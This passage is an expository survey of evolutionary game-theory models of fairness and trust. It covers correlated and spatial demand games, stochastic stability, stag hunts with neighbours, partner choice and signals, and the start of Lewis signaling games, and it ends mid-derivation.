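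They also considered that someone who holds out for a particular kind of partner may end up with none. In another version, they gave fair players greater losses when fair players were rarer, and greedy players greater losses when greedy players were more common. With their chosen cost factor of 0.3, a rare fair player loses 0.06 of a cake per round, and greedy players who make up half of the population lose 0.03 each. Modest players lose nothing. The basin of the mixture grew by about another 13%. This result is weaker than the others, partly because the cost factor is arbitrary. The model also makes fair players lose so much by having them look for one another, even though a modest partner is worth just as much to them. If they only turned greedy partners away, their losses would depend on how many greedy players there were, as the greedy players' own losses do.

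### How much change can the result survive?

D'Arms and colleagues treated correlation as a change in the dynamics, and asked whether fair division would still win if such details varied. Skyrms took this as a question about structural stability, which concerns only very small changes to the equations. The mathematician Maurício Peixoto proved that a model on a plane, such as the triangle, is structurally stable if it has finitely many resting points and cycles, none with an eigenvalue whose real part is zero, and no path leads from one saddle to another.

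Random pairing fails this test because the all-greedy corner has a zero eigenvalue. With $e = 1/5$, a few fair players at that corner meet each other a fifth of the time and earn 1/10, so the zero becomes 1/10 and the model passes. Skyrms ran the test on three models from his book, the third being a game about how signals acquire meaning, and only the correlated demand game passed. He also argued that fair division still wins under rules other than the replicator dynamics, provided that strategies grow when they earn more than average and shrink when they earn less.

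This answers a narrower question than the one Skyrms's critics had raised. Changing the greedy players' correlation from 0.2 to −0.2 is a substantial change, but a modest one is enough to make the mixture stable again, because fair players have an advantage of only 1/60. If fair players keep a correlation of 0.2, the mixture is stable once the greedy players' correlation falls below 1/7. Skyrms concedes that the result does not hold under arbitrary changes in who meets whom, since reducing the correlation far enough leads back to the model with random pairing. He writes that completing the explanation would require "independent arguments for this degree of positive correlation" in the period when the norm evolved.

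Skyrms also guessed that the mixture would become unstable again if fair players found each other, and greedy players avoided each other, at high levels. D'Arms and colleagues had reported that the mixture's basin only grew when they raised both levels together. Arithmetic suggests that Skyrms is right at the upper end. Greedy players in the mixture need half of their meetings to be with modest players, so there must be at least one modest player for every two greedy ones, however well the greedy players avoid each other. The modest share therefore can't fall below 1/3. Against a mixture with that minimum share, a rare fair player earns $\tfrac12\left[e + \tfrac13(1-e)\right]$, which is more than 1/3 once $e$ is above 1/2. Up to a level of about 1/4 on both sides, the two kinds of sorting cancel out, and fair players earn 0.25, as they would with no sorting.

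Fairness wins if people recognise each other's habits very well, but it may not if they recognise them only a little. This is awkward for an explanation that was supposed to need only a small departure from random pairing.

### Kin, neighbours and chosen partners

It therefore matters whether people choose their partners or have to deal with whoever is around. People who interact with kin have little choice of partner, and this is as true of the greedy as of everyone else, so a single $e$ for all strategies makes sense here. For a rare inherited strategy, the biologists' coefficient of relatedness serves as $e$. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Since the threshold is 1/6, fair newcomers could invade the modest-greedy mixture if people shared food only with half-siblings or closer relatives, but not if they shared it only with cousins.

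Skyrms had appealed to the tendency of like to mate with like in populations that don't disperse much. D'Arms and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that people inherit a strategy for this game, and that an account based on genes gives up one of the model's attractions, that it was meant to cover culture too. They allow that teaching would have a similar effect, since children learn from their parents and copy their elders, and people who grow up together are more likely both to have learned the same habits and to deal with one another. But they doubt that people simply absorb strategies in this way. Someone who thinks about the payoffs and finds herself among modest people will not copy them, because she can get 2/3 by being greedy. She does best by copying the people around her only where most of them are fair.

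Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, accepts this objection for cognitively sophisticated agents, although he regards a tendency of like to meet like as central to most evolutionary explanations of cooperative and fair behaviour. His earlier paper *Explaining the social contract* (2001) found that the models were often highly sensitive to the process they were meant to simulate, and proposed simulating the kinds of groups in which human ancestors lived. Such simulations would estimate $e$ instead of leaving the modeller to choose it, and so provide the independent argument that Skyrms asked for.

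In the later paper, Ernst takes up a broader worry, which is that results differ from one game to another and nobody has said which games are about fairness. He proposes three conditions for a "fairness game":

- it has an unfair outcome that rational players might reach, in the sense that it survives when one repeatedly strikes out every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse;
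- it has a different outcome that is fair, which may or may not survive the same procedure;
- the fair outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could get more without somebody else getting less.

The demand game qualifies, as does the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Ernst argues that a mechanism that made the fair outcome more likely in all such games would meet the demand for robustness. His proposal usefully specifies what a general result would have to cover, but it does not settle the dispute about the demand game. Ernst claims that the even split is the only Pareto efficient outcome when two people bargain over a good. By his own definition, a 70–30 split is also efficient, since neither player can get more unless the other gets less, so his third condition doesn't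 distinguish the two splits. Even a mechanism that works in every game would have to exist among the people whose behaviour one wants to explain, and D'Arms and colleagues questioned whether it does.

Their alternative also has a gap. Greedy players in their simulations can sometimes tell that a prospective partner is greedy too, but they use this knowledge only to look for someone else. If they could also ask that partner for 1/3, they would get 1/3 instead of nothing. People perceptive enough to sort their partners would presumably adjust their demands as well, and neither side modelled that. The simulations therefore give good reason to think that Skyrms's assumption needs a defence, but weaker reason to think that thoughtful people would end up with unfair mixtures.

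On the evidence so far, a uniform correlation above 1/6 is enough for fair division in the three-strategy game. Such a correlation is plausible where people cannot easily leave their family or the group that taught them their habits. It is much less plausible in markets and other settings where people can look for partners, and there the outcome again depends on where the population starts. Schamehorn draws a similar conclusion from the rival models, which he thinks make fair division only somewhat more likely than the alternative, rather than nearly universal.

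Location, like kinship, could make similar players meet, and it requires no assumption about genes. Levy's *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* describes how the early models assumed that like meets like, while later ones by Skyrms and Jason McKenzie Alexander derived it from a network of neighbours. Players in these later models interact with their neighbours and copy the ones who do well, so anyone who adopts a strategy lives near somebody who already uses it. Greedy players who are copied therefore end up with greedy neighbours.

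## Do neighbours and mistakes make equal division more likely?

Alexander and Skyrms tested the effect of location. They placed 10,000 simulated agents on a 100-by-100 grid, where each agent's neighbours were the eight agents around her. In every generation, each agent played the ten-dime demand game with all eight neighbours, made the same demand each time, and added up what she got. If her most successful neighbour had a higher total than she did, she copied that neighbour's demand. A coin toss settled ties.

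From random starting points, fair division took over the whole grid in more than 99.5% of runs, compared with 62% under the replicator dynamics. It took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46. In every run that ended differently, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 agents had asked for five dimes at the start. Fair division probably won most of the runs that began this way too. If Alexander and Skyrms drew their starting mixes as evenly as they did for the replicator dynamics, about 1.7% of runs began with so few fair players, but fewer than 0.5% ended without fair division taking over.

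### Is it the neighbours or the copying?

This model differs from the replicator dynamics in that agents keep the same neighbours and always copy the best performer, rather than imitating more gradually. To separate the effects of these two differences, Alexander and Skyrms ran 10,000 trials of each of four combinations. Agents either kept their neighbours or got eight new ones at random each generation. They either copied the most successful neighbour or chose among the more successful demands around them, with probability proportional to how well each had done.

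| Where the run ended | Same neighbours, copy the best | Same neighbours, copy in proportion | New neighbours, copy the best | New neighbours, copy in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 9,972 | 9,973 | 6,833 | 6,964 |
| 4–6 mixture | 26 | 26 | 2,560 | 2,418 |
| 3–7 mixture | 0 | 0 | 550 | 556 |
| 2–8 mixture | 0 | 0 | 54 | 57 |

The published columns total a few runs short of 10,000. The choice of copying rule makes a difference of about one percentage point at most, while keeping the same neighbours adds about thirty. Alexander and Skyrms also tried four neighbours instead of eight, as well as larger neighbourhoods, and found little difference in behaviour.

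### How fairness spreads from an edge

When a straight border separates fair players from a 4–6 mixture, a fair player one row behind it has eight fair neighbours and earns 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. A fair player on the border has that player as a neighbour, so he will change his demand only if somebody across the border earns at least 40 dimes.

A fair player on the border earns 35 dimes, five from each of her five fair neighbours and from two of the three people across the border. Nobody on the mixture's side of the border can earn that much. Someone there who asks for four earns at most 8 × 4 = 32. Someone who asks for six gets nothing from his three fair neighbours, so he earns at most 5 × 6 = 30, even if all his other neighbours ask for four. The people on the mixture's side therefore see fair neighbours doing better than themselves, and when they copy these neighbours the border moves forward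 by a row. A demand-six player farther back can earn up to 48 and may delay this by attracting some of his own neighbours, but no fair player is close enough to copy him.

A high demander on a straight border earns at most five times his own demand, which is 30 in the 4–6 mixture, 35 in the 3–7 mixture, 40 in the 2–8 mixture and 45 in the 1–9 mixture. He can earn more than the fair players behind the border only in the 1–9 mixture. When he does, all eight of his neighbours copy him, including three fair ones. The nine high demanders now form a three-by-three block and get nothing from each other, so the best placed earns 36. In the next generation, fair players win back more ground than they lost.

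This calculation applies to straight borders. At the corner of a fair patch, a demand-six player can have one fair neighbour and seven who ask for four. He then earns 42, and the fair player at the corner copies him. Large patches can survive losing a corner, but small patches consist almost entirely of corners, which may be why some of the runs that started with only a few fair players failed.

Placing players on a grid also answers part of D'Arms and colleagues' objection, because greedy players there can't avoid one another. Alexander (2000) replied to them with a spatial model in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, which he says converges more robustly than either their model or Skyrms's original. But agents on the grid can't move or refuse to deal with a neighbour, so the objection still stands for people who can choose their partners.

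### Other networks and other games

Few real communities are laid out as a grid. Alexander's book *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007) contains simulations of several games on a variety of networks. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, simulated a demand game with demands of 3, 5 and 7 on "small-world" networks. A small-world network starts as a ring of agents, each linked to those nearby, and some of the links are then reconnected at random. Volkov reconnected each link with a probability of one half, so many agents had partners far away. The likely outcome was again that everyone asked for 5. This suggests that fair division does not need neat territories, although people still need to keep the same partners from one round to the next.

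Interacting with neighbours does not reliably promote cooperation in other games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. When a cheat earned 2.8 from a cooperator and two cooperators earned 1.1 each, everybody was cheating within six generations, as the replicator dynamics would predict. When the cheat's payoff was only 1.2, cooperators and cheats coexisted, with some agents switching back and forth. With payoffs of 1.61 and 1.01, cooperators and cheats kept gaining and losing territory, and the population never settled. Cheating earns more against any given partner in all three cases, so the outcome on a grid depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In the demand game, fairness spreads because getting five from every neighbour earns more in total than getting six from only some of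 them.

The economist Herbert Gintis thinks that such simulations reveal little. In his review of Alexander's book, *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, he calls its chapters on particular moral behaviours "classroom exercises in manipulating toy games". He also argues that many simulations are superfluous, because every stable outcome of the replicator dynamics is a Nash equilibrium, so one knows in advance where the population will end up. That is true of his examples, which each have a single stable outcome, but the demand game has several, and one can't tell from the theorem which of them a population will reach. His complaint that the models have only a tenuous relation to social reality is harder to answer. Alexander and Skyrms call their models artificial abstractions, and claim only that dealing with neighbours may be closer to the conditions of early human culture than dealing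 with strangers.

### What happens if people make mistakes

Mistakes can also move a population out of an unfair mixture, even among strangers. The replicator dynamics leaves them out, but real people occasionally try something new or misjudge the situation. Foster and Young, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, pointed out that an evolutionarily stable strategy need not be stable in the long run if such accidents never stop. If people keep making independent mistakes, enough of them will eventually coincide to push the population into another basin of attraction.

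Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, applied this idea to people who know little about each other. Each player sees a sample of what others did in the past, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. Society then switches conventions from time to time, but if mistakes are very rare, it typically spends almost all of its time in one convention, which is called stochastically stable.

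In the driving example, suppose again that matching on the left gives a payoff of 2 and matching on the right gives 1, but with only ten drivers. In each round, drivers take the side that would have had the higher payoff against the previous round's mix, except that each has a 1% chance of taking the other side by mistake. Everyone starts on the right. The left becomes the better side if at least four drivers keep left by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. Switching back takes at least seven mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. Over a long enough period, these drivers spend more than 99.999% of their time on the left, whichever side they started on.

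If mistakes were ten times rarer, the time spent on the left would grow a thousandfold relative to the time spent on the right, but the first switch to the left would take ten thousand times as long. Rarer mistakes therefore make the prediction more certain but slower to come true.

The convention that prevails in the long run is the one that takes the most mistakes to leave, relative to the number needed to reach it. In the driving example this is also the better convention, but in other games, including the stag hunt, it may not be.

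### Counting the mistakes in the demand game

In the 4–6 mixture, everyone averages four dimes. Fair players get five, or nothing if they meet someone who asks for six, so they average more than four only if fewer than 20% of the population asks for six. In a population of 10,000, about 3,333 people ask for six, and at least 1,334 of them must switch to five at about the same time to bring that number below 2,000. The same calculation gives the number who must switch in the other mixtures.

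| Mixture | High demanders out of 10,000 | Must fall below | Switches to five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 3,333 | 2,000 | 1,334 |
| 3–7 | 5,714 | 4,000 | 1,715 |
| 2–8 | 7,500 | 6,000 | 1,501 |
| 1–9 | 8,889 | 8,000 | 890 |

Leaving fair division takes more mistakes than leaving any of the mixtures. As long as more than 80% of the population is fair, fair players average more than four dimes, which is more than anyone who asks for less can get. People who ask for more than five succeed only against the few who ask for less than five, so they average under two dimes. The population therefore returns to fair division unless at least 2,000 people make a mistake at once, whereas at most 1,715 mistakes are needed to escape any of the mixtures. When mistakes are rare enough, the population spends almost all of its time at fair division, whatever its starting point. Young reached the same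 conclusion about bargaining with his own model of learning.

The result depends on how people learn and make mistakes. *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) shows that two kinds of best-response learning lead to different conditions for a bargain to be stochastically stable. The counting above also assumes that all mistakes are about equally likely. If people make some mistakes more often because those mistakes harm them little or might benefit them, a path that needs more mistakes may be more likely than one that needs fewer.

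### How long would it take?

Alexander and Skyrms argue against relying on stochastic stability by asking how long it would take, at any plausible rate of mistakes, for 1,334 people to ask for five at the same time.

Suppose that each person has a 1% chance per round of trying one of the eleven possible demands at random. On average, about three of the 3,333 people who ask for six will try five each round. The probability that 1,334 of them will do so in the same round has more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. Mistakes can also accumulate over several rounds, because under the discrete replicator dynamics a small group of fair players shrinks by only about a sixth per round. But even counting mistakes made by the whole population, there would be only around 50 fair players at any one time.

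Small populations move away from an established pattern far more easily than large ones. In a group of thirty in the 4–6 mixture, ten people ask for six, and the group would escape the mixture if five of them switched. People who bargained ten times a day for 10,000 years would get through about 36 million rounds. That is long enough for the ten drivers to move to the left, but far too short for 10,000 strangers to escape from the 4–6 mixture.

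Stochastic stability can therefore help to explain why a norm is common among many small, long-lived groups that experiment often, even though they started out differently. It can't explain why a large society divides things equally today, because the starting point would still matter after any period that historians could study. Nor does it give people in an unfair mixture any reason to expect the mixture to correct itself in their lifetimes or their great-grandchildren's.

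The wait is much shorter if people deal with neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms started some runs on the grid with no fair players at all. Every demand except four and six died out, and the population ended up alternating between two patterns. They then allowed a little random experimentation. As soon as a very small clump of fair players appeared, it grew steadily until it covered the whole grid. The change no longer requires many mistakes across the population, because a few fair players who live next to each other can do well whatever everyone else is doing. Alexander and Skyrms note that Glenn Ellison found the same kind of contagion in 1993 among players arranged in a circle, in games where they only want to match each other.

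## How can trust get started in a stag hunt?

In the demand game, the cake already exists, but people often have to produce it together first, and each must trust the others to do their part. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the difficulty in 1755 with a story about a group hunting a deer. Each hunter knew that he had to stay at his post, but if a hare came within reach, he would go after it "without scruple". Hume told a similar story about two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they share, a project that fails if either doesn't do his part.

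Game theorists turned Rousseau's story into a two-player game called the stag hunt. Two people who hunt stag together get $S$ each, and a person who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A person who hunts hare gets $H$ whatever the other does, where $0 < H < S$.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | $S$ | 0 |
| Hunt hare | $H$ | $H$ |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so the stag and hare conventions are both strict Nash equilibria.

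### Why not the prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) argues that a theory of the social contract needs two equilibria, one with the contract and one without it. If life without the contract were not an equilibrium, people would have no trouble leaving it, and if life under the contract were not one, the contract would not last. The stag hunt has both. Philosophers more often represent the social contract by the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating always gives a higher payoff. Skyrms calls that choice "remarkably pessimistic", because self-interested people would then neither join a social contract nor keep to an existing one. The stag hunt also fits attempts at reform, with the status quo as the hare and the proposed reform as the stag.

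Some apparent prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts when people expect to meet again. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two cheats get 2 each, while a lone cheat gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another, so pairs play 2.5 rounds on average. Some people always cheat. The others cooperate until their partner cheats, and cheat from then on. Two of these conditional cooperators get 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 each, while a cheat who meets one gets 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 7. Against a cheat, a conditional cooperator gets only 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, while another cheat would get 5.

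Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, but conditional cooperation spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already practises it. If the chance of another round rises to 90%, the threshold falls to one ninth. If the chance is below 50%, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of meeting again can therefore sustain cooperation, but it doesn't explain how cooperation starts among people who all cheat.

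### The best outcome and the safest one

Let $x$ be the share of stag hunters in a large population that pairs off at random. A stag hunter earns $Sx$ on average and a hare hunter earns $H$, so stag hunting spreads only when

$$x > \frac{H}{S}.$$

If a stag is worth 3 and a hare 2, stag hunting spreads only when more than two thirds of the population already hunt stag, so only a third of the possible starting populations lead to cooperation. If 60% hunt stag, stag hunters average 1.8 while hare hunters get 2, so the share of stag hunters shrinks, even though everyone would get 3 if they all hunted stag.

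Bigger hunts need more trust. If a hunt takes $n$ people and fails unless all of them take part, a stag hunter earns $Sx^{n-1}$ on average, and the threshold share of stag hunters becomes $(H/S)^{1/(n-1)}$. With the same payoffs, this is 67% for two people, 82% for three, 96% for ten and 99.96% for a thousand, the number of people Hume thought could not possibly agree to drain a meadow.

Everyone is best off when all hunt stag, so game theorists call that equilibrium payoff dominant. The safer, or risk dominant, equilibrium is the one whose strategy has the higher average payoff for a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Stag gives her $S/2$ on average and hare gives her $H$, so hare is safer whenever $H > S/2$. If a stag is worth 3 and a hare 2, stag averages 1.5 and hare is safer. If a hare were worth only 1, hunting stag would be both the best and the safest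 convention.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that rare mistakes favour the safer convention in a finite population whose members keep making occasional mistakes, for games with two strategies that are each a strict equilibrium. Suppose 100 people hunt in random pairs, and each chooses what would have done best against the previous round's mix. If they all hunt hare, 67 of them must try stag by mistake in the same round before stag becomes the better choice, whereas 34 mistakes are enough to move them from all hunting stag to hare. When mistakes are very rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. Skyrms remarks that adding chance to the model seems only to have shown how a social contract might fall apart.

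However, Skyrms cites experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which people hunted stag despite the risk, and he concludes that the theory needs to be richer. He and others have added neighbours, a choice of partners, and signals to it.

### Neighbours

Fixed neighbours made equal division almost certain in the demand game, but they can hurt stag hunters. Suppose that 100 people stand in a circle, with a stag still worth 3 and a hare 2. Each hunts with both neighbours and makes the choice that would have done better given what those two did last time. Somebody with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare would average 1.5 from stag and 2 from hare, so she hunts hare.

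If two people next to each other switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and their neighbours on both sides join them in the next round. Two more people switch in every round, so everyone is hunting hare after 49 rounds. A group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters shrinks from its edges in the same way. This is why, in Glenn Ellison's study of the stag hunt on a circle, the population still spends most of its time hunting hare but gets there much faster than under random pairing. Contagion between neighbours spreads whichever convention wins at the border between two groups, which here is the safe one, hunting hare.

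The shape of the network can affect whether trust gets started. Skyrms adapts an example by Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts in which one central person, the Huntsman, hunts with everybody else, and the others hunt only with him. Everyone chooses the best reply to what their partners did last, but the Huntsman reconsiders much less often than the rest. If he switches by chance, in either direction, everybody else will probably follow within two rounds. In the long run the group spends about half its time hunting stag. Skyrms presents this as a fable, and the result depends on the Huntsman rarely reconsidering.

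Skyrms reports a more general solution found by Ilan Eshel, Emilia Sansone and Avner Shaked. People hunt with their neighbours, as before, but they copy whoever does well, and they can see farther than they hunt. Take four stag hunters in a row on the circle. The two in the middle earn 3 per hunt and the two at the ends average 1.5, while hare hunters get 2. If a hare hunter next to the row sees only her immediate neighbours, she sees a stag hunter earning 1.5 and a hare hunter earning 2, and doesn't change. If she sees two people on each side, she also sees a stag hunter earning 3, and switches. The row then grows by one person at each end in every round. Two stag hunters in a row would die out, because neither has stag hunters on both sides, so the first few still have to appear close together by chance.

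### Choosing partners

If people can choose whom they hunt with, stag hunters can find each other. The correlation $e$ from the demand game measures how strongly they sort. A rare stag hunter meets another with probability $e$ and so earns $eS$ on average, which is more than $H$ only if $e$ is greater than $H/S$. With a stag worth 3 and a hare worth 2, the correlation must be above 2/3, whereas 1/6 was enough for equal division in the three-strategy demand game. A correlation of 1/5 lowers the share of stag hunters needed at the start only from 67% to 58%.

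Skyrms and Pemantle (2000), in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, showed that simple learning can produce very strong sorting. Each person in a small group starts with equal weights on all the others and chooses partners with probability proportional to the weights. Whatever she earns from a hunt is added to her weight on that partner. The payoffs are 1 for a shared stag and 0.75 for a hare. In a group of ten with starting weights of 1, she has a 1/9 chance of choosing any particular partner at first, and a 2/10 chance of choosing the same partner again after they share one stag. If she hunts stag and her partner hunts hare, she earns nothing and her weights stay the same.

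Stag hunters learn in this way to hunt with each other. Hare hunters also end up mostly meeting each other, although they earn the same from any partner. Stag hunters gradually stop seeking out hare hunters, so the people who still do are mostly other hare hunters, and those meetings strengthen the weights between them.

Skyrms and Pemantle then let people occasionally copy the most successful member of the group. If people change partners much faster than strategies, stag hunters find each other and prosper, and the hare hunters gradually copy them. If partnerships hardly change, stag hunters may be stuck with hare hunters and start hunting hare too. Between these extremes, a small group may end up all hunting stag or all hunting hare, depending partly on early luck. If people choose the best reply to their last partner instead of copying the most successful person, the group divides permanently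 into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny's objection to sorting in the demand game is weaker in the stag hunt. Greedy players have a reason to avoid each other, but a hare hunter gains nothing by avoiding other hare hunters. She would have a slight reason to seek out stag hunters if hares were easier to catch without competition, a variation that Skyrms also counts as a stag hunt. Some laboratory evidence also supports the model. Skyrms cites experiments, including one by Page, Putterman and Unel, in which cooperators with enough information learned to associate with one another and benefited.

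The time needed to reach a stable state is a more serious limit. In Pemantle and Skyrms's *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, people gradually forget the past, so old hunts count for less. Small, stable cliques always form eventually, but how long this takes is very sensitive to the rate of forgetting. At some rates, the final state may be a poor guide to what anyone would observe in a realistic period.

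### Signals before the hunt

Arthur Robson proposed in 1990 that newcomers could recognise each other by a signal that nobody else uses, a kind of secret handshake. They hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else. They get 2 against the established hare hunters, like everybody else, and 3 against each other, so they can invade, though slowly. Starting at 1% of the population, they average 2.01 and take about a hundred rounds of the discrete replicator rule to reach 2%.

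This works as long as hare hunters don't already use the signal for something else. If they do, the newcomers will try to hunt stag with hare hunters and get nothing. In 2005 Zollman modelled players who signal to and play with their neighbours, and there the signal had to be unused only in the immediate surroundings. Once everybody hunts stag, the signal can fall out of use without harm, because hunting stag is the best response to stag hunters. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who faked the signal and cheated would gain.

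Skyrms studied the same idea without assuming that anybody starts with the handshake strategy. Before each hunt, each person sends the other one of two signals that have no meaning at first. A strategy now specifies which signal to send and what to hunt after receiving each signal, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. The signals make the basin of attraction of stag hunting much larger. Adding three signals to the three-strategy demand game likewise makes equal division much more likely.

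Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Skyrms tested signals in a small population with rare innovations, and found that more signals meant more time spent hunting stag. Four or five signals were enough to turn a game that had favoured hare into one that favoured stag. With six signals, players can cooperate most of the time even in the prisoner's dilemma, but only through a cycle that keeps repeating. Some players use a signal to recognise cooperators, others fake it to exploit them, and cooperators then recover with another signal.

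### Hunting first, bargaining afterwards

The stag hunt assumes that hunters share the stag equally, and the demand game assumes that they already have something to share. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, put the two games together. Players first choose between stag and hare. If either chooses hare, they get the payoffs of the stag hunt. If both choose stag, they catch a pie of size $C$ and play the three-strategy demand game over it, asking for 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. He treats hare hunters as a single strategy, because nobody ever finds out what they would have demanded. With a pie of 6, the player on the left gets:

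| | Meets modest stag hunter | Meets fair stag hunter | Meets greedy stag hunter | Meets hare hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest stag hunter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fair stag hunter | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy stag hunter | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare hunter | $H$ | $H$ | $H$ | $H$ |

Suppose everyone hunts stag, half modest and half greedy. Both types average $C/3$, which is 2 here. If a hare is worth 1, a hare hunter who joins them does worse than they do, and the unequal arrangement is stable, as it is in the demand game alone. If a hare is worth 2.5, the hare hunter does better and the arrangement breaks down. Fair hunters get 3 each, which is still more than a hare is worth. In general, unequal division is unstable when $H$ is between $C/3$ and $C/2$, and the only stable outcomes are that everyone hunts hare or that everyone hunts stag and divides it equally.

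An unfair population can end up hunting hare instead of becoming fair. When a hare is worth 2.5, modest stag hunters do worse than hare hunters against every partner, so they die out. Greedy stag hunters then have nobody left to exploit, and everyone ends up hunting hare. They get 2.5 each, more than the 2 they averaged before but less than the 3 they would get from equal division.

### Does the combined game produce more fairness?

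Wagner set the pie at 4, varied the value of a hare from 0.05 to 1.6, and followed 50,000 random starting populations for each value. In the demand game alone, about 71.7% of starting populations led to equal division. Among populations in the combined game that ended up hunting stag, a larger share than this divided equally at every value of the hare, and all of them did once the hare was worth more than 4/3.

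A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing, whatever she would have demanded. Under the continuous replicator equation, hare hunters therefore slow down the contest among modest, fair and greedy stag hunters without changing its course. They cannot make a population fair if it would otherwise have ended in the modest-greedy mixture, although they may lead it to give up hunting stag. Some populations on their way to equal division also give up, so fewer than 71.7% of all starting populations end up dividing a stag equally. The basin of fair division is larger in the combined game only as a proportion of the populations that cooperate, a qualification missing from Wagner's description of it as larger.

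The proportion rises because fair hunters are better at displacing hare hunters. With a pie of 6 and a hare worth 1, fair hunters gain ground if they make up more than a third of the population. An equal mixture of modest and greedy hunters needs more than half. So when hunters have an alternative to cooperating, unfair cooperation dies out more often than fair cooperation.

Wagner also found that, when a hare is worth little compared with the pie, cooperation itself is more likely than in a separate stag hunt where both hunters get half of the pie. This may be partly because of how he chose the starting populations. With three kinds of stag hunter and one kind of hare hunter, a random population starts with 75% stag hunters on average, compared with 50% in the separate stag hunt. To address this, Wagner reran the model with three kinds of hare hunter. Cooperation was still more likely, but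 for a narrower range of payoffs.

Even this version doesn't make the comparison equal, because any given three strategies in a random mix of six rarely make up a very small share of the population. If bargaining made no difference and a hare were worth a quarter of a hunter's share of the stag, cooperation would evolve from 75% of the starting points with two strategies and from 90% with three of each kind. The result that unequal division is unstable when hares are valuable is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the choice of starting populations.

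### One habit for several games

In Zollman's combination of the demand game and the ultimatum game, players don't have to cooperate first, but fairness also did better than in the separate games. Zollman takes this to confirm a conjecture that the complexity of people's real environment helps explain why fairness evolved.

Combining games can also explain behaviour that looks irrational in one of them. In ultimatum experiments, people often reject very small offers, although accepting would leave them better off. Skyrms and Zollman (2010), in *Evolutionary considerations in the framing of social norms*, show how evolution could produce a norm that treats two economically different situations as the same, leading to choices that seem irrational in each. On this account, a person who rejects a small offer may be following a rule that evolved for bargaining in general, where the two sides are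 usually on more equal terms than in the laboratory.

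## How do signals get meaning without prior agreement?

The stag hunters of the last section could use signals that meant nothing at first to find partners they could trust. Explaining the meaning of such signals by agreement is circular, because people need a language to reach an agreement. The philosopher W. V. Quine used this circularity to question whether conventions of meaning could be the basis of logic. Lewis's 1969 book on convention was partly a reply to him, and it contains a game in which signals could come to mean something without any agreement.

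Suppose a lookout can see whether a leopard or an eagle is coming, and her partner can't. She makes one of two calls, A or B. He then either climbs a tree, which is right for a leopard, or hides in a bush, which is right for an eagle. Both get 1 if he does the right thing and 0 if he doesn't, whichever call she made. This is a signaling game, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal with no prior meaning, and a receiver acts on the signal.

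### Two codes that work equally well

The lookout and her partner each have four strategies. If leopards and eagles are equally likely, each of them gets the following on average.

| | Climb on A, hide on B | Hide on A, climb on B | Always climb | Always hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for leopard, B for eagle | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B for leopard, A for eagle | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
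| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two combinations always succeed. Lewis called them signaling systems, and they are the game's only strict Nash equilibria. The game also has pooling equilibria, in which the lookout makes the same call whatever she sees and her partner ignores it.

Swapping A and B turns one signaling system into the other and leaves every payoff the same, so the players can't work out which to use by thinking about the game. Lewis suggested that one of them might be salient. For example, to warn people about quicksand, one could plant a scarecrow up to its chest in the sand. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, objects that the scarecrow warns only those who already see it as standing for a person in danger, which is the kind of understanding the theory has to explain. In harder cases, such as A and B, nothing stands out. Lewis also relied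 on common knowledge to keep a convention in place, and Huttegger, following Skyrms, asks how people could know so much about each other before they could communicate.

### One code and two muddles

An evolutionary model needs no such knowledge. Skyrms began with one large population whose members are lookouts half of the time and partners the other half, and with only three strategies. Signalers call A for a leopard and B for an eagle, and they climb on A and hide on B. The other two strategies, which Skyrms calls antisignaling strategies, each get half of this the wrong way round. Reversed responders call like signalers but hide on A and climb on B. Reversed callers respond like signalers but call B for a leopard and A for an eagle. The player on the left gets:

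| | Meets signaler | Meets reversed responder | Meets reversed caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaler | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reversed responder | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed caller | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The two muddled types understand each other perfectly but never their own kind. Let $s$, $r$ and $c$ be the shares of signalers, reversed responders and reversed callers. Signalers earn $\tfrac12(1+s)$ on average, and the whole population averages $s + 2rc$, so the signalers' lead over the average is

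$$\tfrac12(1-s) - 2rc .$$

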